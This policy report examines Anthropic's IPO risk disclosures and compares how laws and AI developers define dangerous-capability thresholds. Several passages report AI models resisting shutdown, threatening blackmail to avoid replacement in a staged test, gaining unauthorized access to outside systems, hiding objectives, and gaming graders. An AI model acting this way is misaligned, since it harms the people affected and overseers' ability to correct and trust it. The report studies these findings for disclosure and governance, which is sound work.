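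Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on June 1, 2026 and amended it five times before publishing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The risk section grew from 80 pages in an early version that Reuters saw in September (TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity*, 2026) to 93 of the 335 pages in the public version (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). On November 2, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

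A second amendment on November 10 added the price range. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) calculates that this range values the company at between $916 billion and $1.02 trillion, before counting employees' stock options and similar rights. Anthropic (2026) said that day that the registration had not yet taken effect, so it could not yet sell shares. SEC staff read such filings and send comments, but the agency doesn't vouch for them. The cover of the S-1 states that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

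On *misuse*, Anthropic warns that people could use its models to develop weapons, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Its safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company concedes that these safeguards may go out of date, that attackers may get around them, and that someone may switch them off by accident. It checks customers' identities more thoroughly in some sales channels than in others. It says that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgment call, and it doesn't promise to recognize every capability it ought to restrict. It also says that in September 2025 it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack roughly 30 targets, a few of which the group broke into.

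The admission that customer checks vary by sales channel may be the most useful of these to an outsider, because it is specific to the company, whereas any developer could say that its safeguards might fail. An investor could follow it up by asking what share of revenue comes through the channel with the weakest checks.

On *loss of control*, Anthropic says models could resist shutdown, manipulate people and take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention". It also reports that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* adds that the sessions lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work and that Anthropic blames a configuration error by an outside testing partner. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or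 tried to evade oversight.

Press accounts of Anthropic's IPO filing conflict on whether its models have already shown behavior resembling blackmail. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic says AI models, including its own, have done so. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* presents blackmail as a concern about future systems and says the company isn't alleging that Claude behaves this way now. Mills's account fits Anthropic's earlier statements better. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a staged test in which the model learned that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs, even when told that its replacement shared its values.

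A company can face legal liability for warning investors that something could happen when it already has. Facebook used to warn investors that others *could* misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2019 it paid the SEC $100 million to settle charges over this, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over it as well. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the case. A developer that has seen a behavior in testing, such as a model resisting shutdown, should therefore state that it happened, in what kind of test and how often, and whether anyone has seen it in ordinary use, rather than say only that its models "could" do it.

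*Awareness of being tested* matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Anthropic tells investors, more broadly, that models have become better at getting around oversight, including by concealing objectives their developers never intended, and that some, including its own, have been involved in attempts to manipulate the systems that grade them. The company's safety documents are more specific. The *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

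*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports signs of evaluation awareness influencing a choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In this forum post, cheema complains that the company barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. An investor deciding how far to trust the company's safety tests would have the same complaint.

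On *AI-driven research*, Anthropic says in its filing that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. It warns that a model with unintended goals could undermine that research or plant flaws in its successors. Its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle cases. New models might also arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. Yet Mowshowitz reads this self-improvement as the company's core business plan, which Anthropic says it must carry out to avoid losing to its rivals.

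In the passages on danger that reporters have quoted, the only numbers describe things that have already happened: four models, 30 targets, 34 hours. The passages give no probability or cost for anything that might happen next, though Anthropic does say that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe. The financial figures are far more exact. The first amendment lists $895.4 billion of contractual obligations, and Anthropic estimates a further $150 billion to $175 billion for arrangements without a fixed price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that a single set of agreements for computing power will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. But Anthropic left the whole table of obligations blank in every confidential draft and in the first public version.

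Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a catastrophe has no stated price as a contract does. But Anthropic has told other readers roughly how likely it thinks some dangers are. In the *Risk Report* it argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment (goals or behavior its developer didn't intend) that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". These terms aren't numerical, but they commit the company to more than "could" does. Someone who reads only the S-1 learns what might hurt the company, but not how likely the company thinks it is. Because a plaintiff's lawyer will compare the two documents, the drafter of such a filing should compare them first.

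### How much the length tells a reader

The risk section is 69,800 words long by Mills's count, and would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute. The risk section for the IPO of Facebook, now Meta, was 15,600 words. SpaceX, whose AI division competes with Anthropic, used 38 pages out of more than 250 for its risk section. OpenAI has been slower to go public, and Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* puts its expected offering in 2027.

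These word counts are a poor measure of candor or danger. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, filed 50,400 words of risk factors, although its products are not considered a threat to civilization. Much of Anthropic's section concerns chip supplies, cloud contracts, regulation and the company's unusual share structure. Jay Ritter, an IPO specialist at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

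Readers disagree about how strongly the filing warns of danger. Mills calls its warnings the wildest in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and by treating control of AI as a fairly ordinary problem. Both could be right, since Mills is comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz is comparing the filing with how dangerous he believes the technology to be.

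Investors can read the warnings as a sales pitch too, because a product that could threaten humanity must be very powerful. The founders also tell shareholders in their letter that helping the world avoid AI's dangers is a large part of why they started the company.

### Studies of other companies' filings

Most companies that write about AI risk use AI but don't build it. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) covers more than 30,000 annual reports on Form 10-K from over 7,000 companies across five years. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, but over time they wrote more about cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI. Many disclosures were generic or included little about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

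A tenfold rise in mentions is weak evidence that useful information increased as much. Law firms circulate model language, and a company that omits a risk its competitors mention will look careless if the risk materializes. A sentence such as "our use of AI may expose us to liability" counts toward the 43 percent without informing investors.

Ilan Strauss and co-authors looked at Form 8-K instead. Of more than 7,800 filings that dealt with AI, about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. This is partly because companies often use the form to publish press releases about earnings and new deals, whereas Item 105 requires the annual report to contain bad news. Even so, investors get good news about AI within days, tied to a particular product or contract, but read about the risks once a year in general terms.

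Neither study can show how developers describe dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic and OpenAI weren't listed companies in the years the 10-K study covered, and an ordinary retailer or bank has no dangerous capabilities to report.

### Business effects or dangers to everyone

Strauss and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who works with him on AI disclosure, want companies to disclose the material effects of AI on their business and not abstract capabilities. The difference shows in two sentences that the developer with the new hacking model might write:

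- "Our model solved 70 percent of a set of hacking exercises."
- "We will sell the model's advanced security features only to customers whose identity we have checked, and we expect this to reduce next year's revenue by $300 million."

The first sentence is of little use to an investor. The second contains a forecast that anyone can check a year later, and it shows that the company takes the capability seriously enough to give up sales. Disclosing business effects also makes it harder for a company to boast about a test score while appearing to admit a risk.

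This approach can miss dangers because they may not affect the business until somebody gets hurt. If the same developer sold the hacking features to everyone, it would have no lost revenue to disclose. The more careless company would therefore disclose less, at least until someone sued it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects more broadly that Anthropic covers the risks to investors at length but says little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public.

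As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must have its directors balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects, but that duty doesn't add to what Item 105 requires it to disclose. Its founders will hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. New shareholders alarmed by a disclosed danger can therefore sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders on those matters.

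The state safety laws already create something like Chakravorti's second prospectus, but with much smaller penalties. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, while the hypothetical claim by Anthropic's shareholders earlier in this section came to $19.8 billion. A company will put more legal work into a securities filing that could cost it billions than into a safety report, even if the safety report deals with graver harms. It makes sense to put capabilities and test results in the safety report and costs, delays and lost sales in the securities filing, with cross-references between them.

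### The SEC's direction

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency but can't make rules, proposed that companies state what they mean by "artificial intelligence", describe how their board oversees its use, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. This is close to what Strauss and O'Reilly want. The proposal would do little about dangerous capabilities, because it covers how a company uses AI, not what other people could do with the company's AI. In July 2026 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies and civil-society groups, published nonbinding draft recommendations.

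SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said that existing rules cover the material effects of AI, and that the agency shouldn't write a new requirement for every new technology. In January 2026 he opened a review of Regulation S-K meant to limit its requirements to material information. If materiality became the only standard, companies would decide for themselves whether to disclose matters that specific rules now require them to disclose.

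Relying on the materiality test might produce shorter and better filings on most subjects. Ninety-three pages of risk factors suggest that the present system does little to protect shareholders from trivia. But the test gives no clear answer for a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand, so one developer could lawfully report a finding to investors while another with identical test results lawfully left it out.

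Enforcement is unlikely to settle the matter soon. The SEC's early AI cases concerned companies that exaggerated what their technology could do. In March 2024, for example, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. On October 30, 2026, four days after Anthropic's filing became public, the SEC's enforcement director warned about AI disclosure. A case against a company that understated a danger would be harder to bring, because the agency would have to show that the danger was material before anything had gone wrong.

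A specific trigger for disclosure would avoid some of this difficulty. The SEC could, for instance, require a listed developer to file a Form 8-K within four business days whenever a model crosses a capability threshold in the developer's own safety framework, or the developer delays a release because of safety tests. The developer could then decide whether to file without multiplying an unknown probability by an unlimited harm. But the rule's effectiveness would depend on the framework's definitions, because a company could file less often by raising its thresholds or wording them more loosely.

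## Writing the definition of a dangerous capability

"The model poses a biological risk" is too vague to serve as a capability threshold. Some readers would apply it to any model that can explain how viruses spread, and others only to one that could guide a terrorist through making a weapon. A more usable version would be: "With this model, a person with an undergraduate science degree could make a known biological weapon able to kill 1,000 people, which the same person could not have done with the tools of 2021." This version specifies the domain of harm, the person the model helps, what that person becomes able to do, the baseline and the scale of harm. It also bases the threshold on what the model makes possible rather than on how likely an attack is.

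### Choosing the terms

A developer can't test for every conceivable harm, so it has to pick a few domains. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability if it can trace a plausible path from the capability to severe harm and can build tests that closely follow the danger. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that the same attackers couldn't cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three domains qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up AI research, including research on its own successors.

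Requiring a test makes sense because a company wouldn't know when it had crossed a threshold it couldn't measure, but a capability can be dangerous even if nobody has a test for it. OpenAI therefore keeps a second list of "research categories" for which it is still working out the dangers or the tests, including nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to survive and copy itself. The rule that harm must be immediate or irremediable excludes damage that builds up slowly enough for people to respond. A model that made online fraud a little more profitable every month would probably not qualify, even though it might cost the public more over ten years than one large cyberattack.

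A definition might name novices as the people helped because there are so many of them. Far more people have a science degree than have handled a dangerous pathogen. Experts are fewer, but they need less help to succeed and are more likely to make a new kind of weapon. Government weapons programs already employ specialists, so a model may add little to their abilities, but supplying one missing skill to such a program could do more harm than helping any individual. A definition that covers only help to "users" or "actors" would miss a model that acts on its own.

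A definition can describe the new ability loosely or exactly. The phrase "significantly help" leaves plenty of room for argument. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organization that evaluates AI models, is more exact about hacking: a model reaches the threshold if it solves, half the time, offensive exercises that would take a median human expert eight hours. Anyone with the exercises could check this, but the figure doesn't measure how much damage the model would do outside them, where there may be no known solution and somebody may be watching the network. METR offers the template as an illustration, not a recommendation.

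The choice of baseline can greatly change the increase in risk that a developer reports. Suppose 5 percent of novices could complete some laboratory exercise with the tools of 2021, and a developer then releases five models, each of which raises that share by 5 percentage points. With the fifth model, 30 percent of novices succeed, which is 25 points more than in 2021 but only 5 points more than with the fourth model. A developer that always used its previous model as the baseline could make novices six times as likely to succeed without ever reporting a large increase.

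A fixed date prevents this, but it doesn't show what withholding the new model would achieve. If anyone can download a free model that gets novices to 25 percent, withholding the fifth model protects the public only from the last 5 points. A company should probably report both figures, since they measure different things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes some way toward this by committing the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small next to that of other developers. A fixed date also gets harder to use as time passes. Researchers can't easily give today's test subjects the internet of 2021, because search engines now answer many questions with AI.

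A low threshold for the scale of harm covers more events, while a high one focuses attention on the worst. OpenAI says it chose its threshold to focus on the worst harms and that it has other safeguards for lesser ones. But a company with a high threshold may neglect the risk of an attack that would kill 300 people because it wouldn't count as "severe".

The developer also has to decide whether to define the threshold by capability, risk or outcome. Suppose a model can break into well-defended networks, but only 200 carefully vetted customers can use it. The model meets a capability threshold but may not meet a risk threshold, because risk also depends on safeguards and likely attackers. An outcome threshold specifies a particular harm, such as a week-long power cut in a large city, and covers a model only if it would enable somebody to cause that harm.

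### The legal definitions

A *catastrophic risk*, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

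- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (CBRN, in the usual abbreviation);
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an attack that kills 10 people and seriously injures 45 others would be large enough, though one that kills exactly 50 and injures nobody would not. The phrase "single incident" is harder to apply. If a model acting alone defrauds 2,000 companies of $1 million each, the total is $2 billion, but the act doesn't specify whether this is one incident or 2,000. The Basel Committee settled the same problem for banks by counting all losses with a common root cause as one event.

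The act has three exclusions. One covers lawful activity of the federal government. Another covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. The most important exclusion, which sets the act's baseline, is for information that anyone can already get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Because the other source can't be a foundation model, a developer can't exclude an answer on the ground that a rival's model gives it too.

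This exclusion works well for a fact in a textbook but less well for the help a model gives in conversation. Suppose a user describes a failed experiment and the model works out what went wrong. Every principle it applies may be published, but the diagnosis of that particular experiment isn't. A developer could argue that the information is public, and a regulator could reply that it isn't available in a "substantially similar" form. I expect the regulator would have the stronger argument, but the act doesn't settle the question.

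The figures and routes in the definition may also go a long time without review. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations cover the terms that determine which models and companies the law applies to, but not "catastrophic risk."

New York and Illinois follow California's definition closely, except for the clause that excludes lost share value from property damage. New York's legislature first passed a version that used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The choice of 50 rather than 100 has no technical basis, but using the same number in all three states lets a developer write one assessment.

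The European Union has no such number. The AI Act defines a *systemic risk* as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The code of practice names four such risks that every signatory has to assess, which METR sets out in its template:

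- *Cyber offence* means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- *CBRN* means enabling attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.
- *Loss of control* means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Harmful manipulation* means enabling the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior, by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers.

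In Europe's definitions of cyber offence and CBRN risk, a model can contribute by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the damage they can do. This covers a criminal who directs the model at every step, whom California's cyber clause seems to leave out. A campaign that used a model to swing an election would fall under harmful manipulation in Europe, but it would ordinarily not count in California because lying to voters isn't on the state's list of routes and doesn't necessarily cause deaths.

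The code gives no numbers but requires developers to write their own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes the relevant measure. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. SB 53 only says that thresholds "may" have several tiers, so a Californian developer could keep a single threshold that all its models have already crossed.

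### The developers' definitions

OpenAI defines two capability levels in each domain. A *High* capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards before release. A *Critical* capability creates an unprecedented kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to equipment.

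In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. The hacking model from the first section of this report would qualify. A model is Critical if it develops working attacks of every severity on many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new strategies against such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied these 2025 definitions in September 2026, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the framework.

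OpenAI's separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses the EU's four risk categories and, to match SB 53, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. California's figure of 50 also counts serious injuries, while OpenAI's mentions only "fatalities", though the word "including" before it leaves room for injuries. The threshold for harm is at least 40 times lower in deaths and 200 times lower in dollars than in the *Preparedness Framework*. Yet the top two tiers for biological and chemical threats repeat that document's High and Critical definitions almost word for word. If the same capability thresholds can serve for 50 deaths and for several thousand, the stated scale of harm has little effect on where OpenAI sets them.

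The compliance document has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This may well be true of influence campaigns, which depend on what people do with the model's output, but having no tiers is hard to reconcile with the code's requirement of measurable ones. The document is a public summary, so OpenAI may have given the European Commission more information.

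Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic describes such a team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, and it sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It is still hard to judge whether the team could manage without the specialist, but experts who disagree will at least be answering the same question.

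Either of two developments would meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research. The first is that its models become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The pace has doubled if developers make two normal years' progress in one year. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling each researcher's output might not be enough to double the pace, because other things, such as a shortage of chips, can hold research back.

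Anthropic compares the new rate of progress with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, so that it doesn't mistake a good year for a change of pace. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a similar but stricter test, which requires a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress, that would meet Anthropic's numerical test but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's alternative test, a research agent better than any human scientist, might be met sooner.

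Anthropic's other threshold covers models that have enough access and ability to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what Anthropic calls its plain meaning, for dangers such as existential threats. It leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents, so readers of Anthropic's publications need to check which meaning of the term applies.

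Google DeepMind sets its *critical capability levels* by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determining the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the CBRN level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 the company added *tracked capability levels*, which trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change.

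*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Meta's policy, which starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, among highly skilled people. Under each outcome, Meta lists "threat scenarios" that could lead to it, and a model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of them. The word "uniquely" makes this test hard to meet. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each could say that its own model wasn't the only way to carry out the attack.

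xAI relies more on numerical benchmarks. In its August 2025 framework, the company accepted a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This is easy to check and reflects what users actually encounter, but it measures the model's willingness to help, not its ability. Two models with the same refusal rate could differ enormously in what a user would gain from the answers that got through, or from a stolen copy with the refusals trained away.

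| Definition | Domain | Who gains what ability | Baseline | Scale of harm | Where the line is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (New York and Illinois similar) | CBRN weapons; autonomous cyberattacks and crimes; evading control | Anyone, for weapons; the model itself, for the rest | Public information from sources other than foundation models | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property | Risk of a stated outcome |
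| EU code of practice | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Malicious actors face lower barriers or can do more damage; the model escapes control | No fixed date | Large, without a number | Risk, with capability tiers that developers write |
| OpenAI, High | Biology and chemistry | Novices can create known threats | Tools of 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Capability |
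| OpenAI, Critical | Biology and chemistry | Experts can create new threats, or the model can do everything itself | No fixed date | As above | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI self-improvement | The model outdoes human researchers, or progress is five times as fast | Pace of 2024 | As above | Capability or observed pace |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds can make and use them | No fixed date | "Catastrophic", without a number | Capability |
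| Anthropic, CB-2 | New chemical and biological weapons | Well-resourced teams can do without a leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Capability |
| Anthropic, AI research | Automated research | The model replaces research staff, or progress is twice as fast | Progress without much help from AI | No number | Capability or observed pace |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | CBRN | Low to medium resourced actors can do more harm | No generative AI | "Severe", without a number | Capability, judged by added expected harm |
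| Meta (as of December 2025) | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity | Varies with the outcome and threat scenario | Whether the model "uniquely" enables the scenario | "Catastrophic" | Outcome |
| xAI (August 2025) | Malicious use | Users get answers to restricted queries | None | None in the cutoff | Behavior with safeguards in place |

### A trained biologist and a known pathogen

Suppose a biologist with a doctorate and years of laboratory experience, working from published research, has a 10 percent chance of reproducing a known pathogen that could kill several hundred people. With a new model's help, the chance rises to 40 percent. Someone with only an undergraduate degree fails with or without the model.

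This model doesn't reach OpenAI's High level, which concerns novices, or its Critical level, which requires a new threat or a model that does all the work. It also falls between Anthropic's two thresholds, because CB-1 is about people with basic training and CB-2 is about new weapons. But Microsoft's framework describes almost exactly this case, an expert with doctoral training who gets some help with a known threat, and rates the model medium, below high and critical.

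Google DeepMind's definition depends on an actor's resources, not education. A biologist working alone with little money could count as a low-resourced actor, so the model might reach the critical level if several hundred deaths count as "severe". The biologist's skill fits Meta's outcome about known high-impact weapons, but the scenarios METR quotes involve a well-resourced group, so one person with a home laboratory would probably not fit. xAI's cutoff would depend on how often the model refused to answer.

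Under SB 53 the biologist's training doesn't matter. The act refers to "expert-level assistance" without specifying who receives it, and several hundred deaths is well above the threshold of 50. The model would count if the risk is foreseeable and material and if its help goes beyond what is already public. The rise from 10 to 40 percent suggests that its help does go further, since the biologist had the published research in both cases. In Europe the developer would have to assess the model under CBRN anyway, but it would be unclear whether tripling or quadrupling an expert's chances "significantly" lowers a barrier.

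A developer could truthfully report that a model is below the developer's own thresholds even though the model poses a catastrophic risk as California defines it. OpenAI's compliance document contains this tension. Its lowest CBRN tier includes models that lower barriers for experts, but its definition of systemic risk starts at 50 deaths. SB 53 requires a summary of the catastrophic risk assessment, and "the model did not reach High" is not such a summary by itself.

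Helping experts, the case in the gap, may be more dangerous than helping novices. Suppose a million novices have a relevant degree, 10,000 people have the expert's training, and 1 in 100,000 of each group would attempt an attack. On average, 10 novices and 0.1 experts would try. A model that raised the novices' chance of success from zero to 1 in 10,000 would add 0.001 expected successful attacks. The invented model, which raises the experts' chance by 30 percentage points, would add 0.03, or thirty times as many. Under other assumptions the novices would matter more, but a drafter who names only novices is making an assumption about these numbers and should state it.

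A developer could easily close the gap by adding a threshold for experts and known weapons, or by defining the people helped as "anyone who could not otherwise have done it". The second wording covers everybody, but it requires the developer to test the model with experts, who are scarce and expensive, as well as students.

### Capability or outcome

The best argument for drawing the line at capability is that a developer can test for it before release. Whether an attack kills 50 people depends on who attempts it, what the police notice and how quickly hospitals respond, and a developer knows little about any of these. An outcome estimate also gives a company many chances to be optimistic. If an attack has five stages and a company halves its estimate of the chance of success at each one, no single change looks outrageous, but the estimated chance of the whole attack falls by a factor of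 2⁵ = 32. If the line is drawn at capability, any dispute is about what the model did in a test, which outsiders with access can repeat.

The best argument for drawing lines by outcome is that the public cares about outcomes, and the same capability can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. A model that finds flaws in old software is less dangerous after everyone has installed the repairs, yet it still crosses the same capability line. More importantly, a model can become more dangerous while its test scores stay the same. If a laboratory service starts taking orders from anyone without checking them, a model that was safe last year may now enable an attack. Outcome lines can also cover a route to disaster that nobody thought of when writing the list of capabilities.

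Capability lines go out of date because the people who write them have to guess which abilities will matter. With outcome lines, companies tend to conclude that the line hasn't been crossed until it is too late, because they can nearly always find a stage of the attack that seems unlikely to succeed. The second failure is worse for a rule that triggers safeguards before release, so capability lines suit such a rule better. The definition still needs an outcome to explain why the line is where it is. Google DeepMind's method of working backward from severe harm combines the two, as does SB 53, which defines the catastrophe by its outcome and then requires developers to describe capability thresholds for it.

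The combination only works if the developer publishes the connecting steps. For the novice threshold at the start of this section, it would need to explain why an undergraduate degree is the right level of skill, which obstacle the model removes, and which obstacles remain between a finished weapon and 1,000 deaths. An outside biologist could then point out that one of those obstacles had disappeared, and the developer would have to defend the threshold or lower it.

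## Deciding whether a model falls inside the category

A threshold has no effect until someone decides that a particular model has crossed it. The developer makes that decision, usually shortly before a release, based on evidence that seldom matches the threshold's wording.

### The usual procedure

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, describes a typical procedure. The company begins with a *threat model*, an account of who might do the harm, what steps they would have to complete and where they would probably get stuck. It can't ask volunteers to complete those steps, so it uses proxy tests, which require similar skills but produce nothing dangerous. In one, the model predicts which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. The company runs many of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual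 training to refuse, because refusals would hide what the model knows.

Specialists then use the model to draw up plans on paper, and other specialists grade the results. Anthropic's own experts write up the findings, and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy, makes the final decision.

This procedure relies on a chain of three inferences. A good score on a proxy test suggests that the model has a skill, the skill suggests that the model can help with one stage of an attack, and help with one stage suggests that an attacker is more likely to complete the whole attack. If the inferences are independent, someone who is 80 percent sure of each should be only about 51 percent sure of the conclusion (0.8³).

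### Vague words at the border

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for replacing a world-leading specialist in developing new ones. The first decision depends on what "significantly help" means, and the second depends on what "functionally substitute" means. Anthropic expressed doubt about both decisions.

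The automated tests for CB-1 gave mixed results. The model scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers 0.80 notable. It scored 0.56 on virology questions with images, far above the experts' average of 0.221. In an exercise on evading the screening of DNA orders, it produced workable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens, but even Anthropic's lower level of concern required all 10. The CB-1 threshold is about people with an undergraduate degree, but no such person attempted a task in any of these tests. Anthropic says it would put the model in CB-1 "by default" unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

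The strongest sign of CB-2 came from an exercise on plant disease. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a skilled user of AI models, had 16 hours to design a defense against an imaginary engineered fungus that attacks rice. Three teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a generalist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

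Anthropic infers that the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5) even if all the teams were equally good. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

On the other hand, experts found that the model rarely came up with anything new and continued with plans after finding flaws in them. Anthropic also couldn't test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. The company concluded that Mythos 5 can't replace world-class expertise in most areas but perhaps can in a few, which puts it "near the border" of CB-2.

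The definition doesn't specify how many areas are enough. It describes a team that completes a whole project, from design to deployment, that would otherwise have required recruiting one leading specialist. A reader who stresses the whole project would probably agree with Anthropic. Another could point out that a well-funded team may lack only one specialist, in which case a model that replaces that person is enough.

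Because it was uncertain, Anthropic thus placed Mythos 5 in the lower category, CB-1, but not in the higher one, CB-2. The first decision required little new work, because Anthropic already had CB-1 safeguards from earlier models. It was more cautious than the CB-2 decision required, and released the model to the public under another name, Claude Fable 5, with new filters that restrict advanced biology research.

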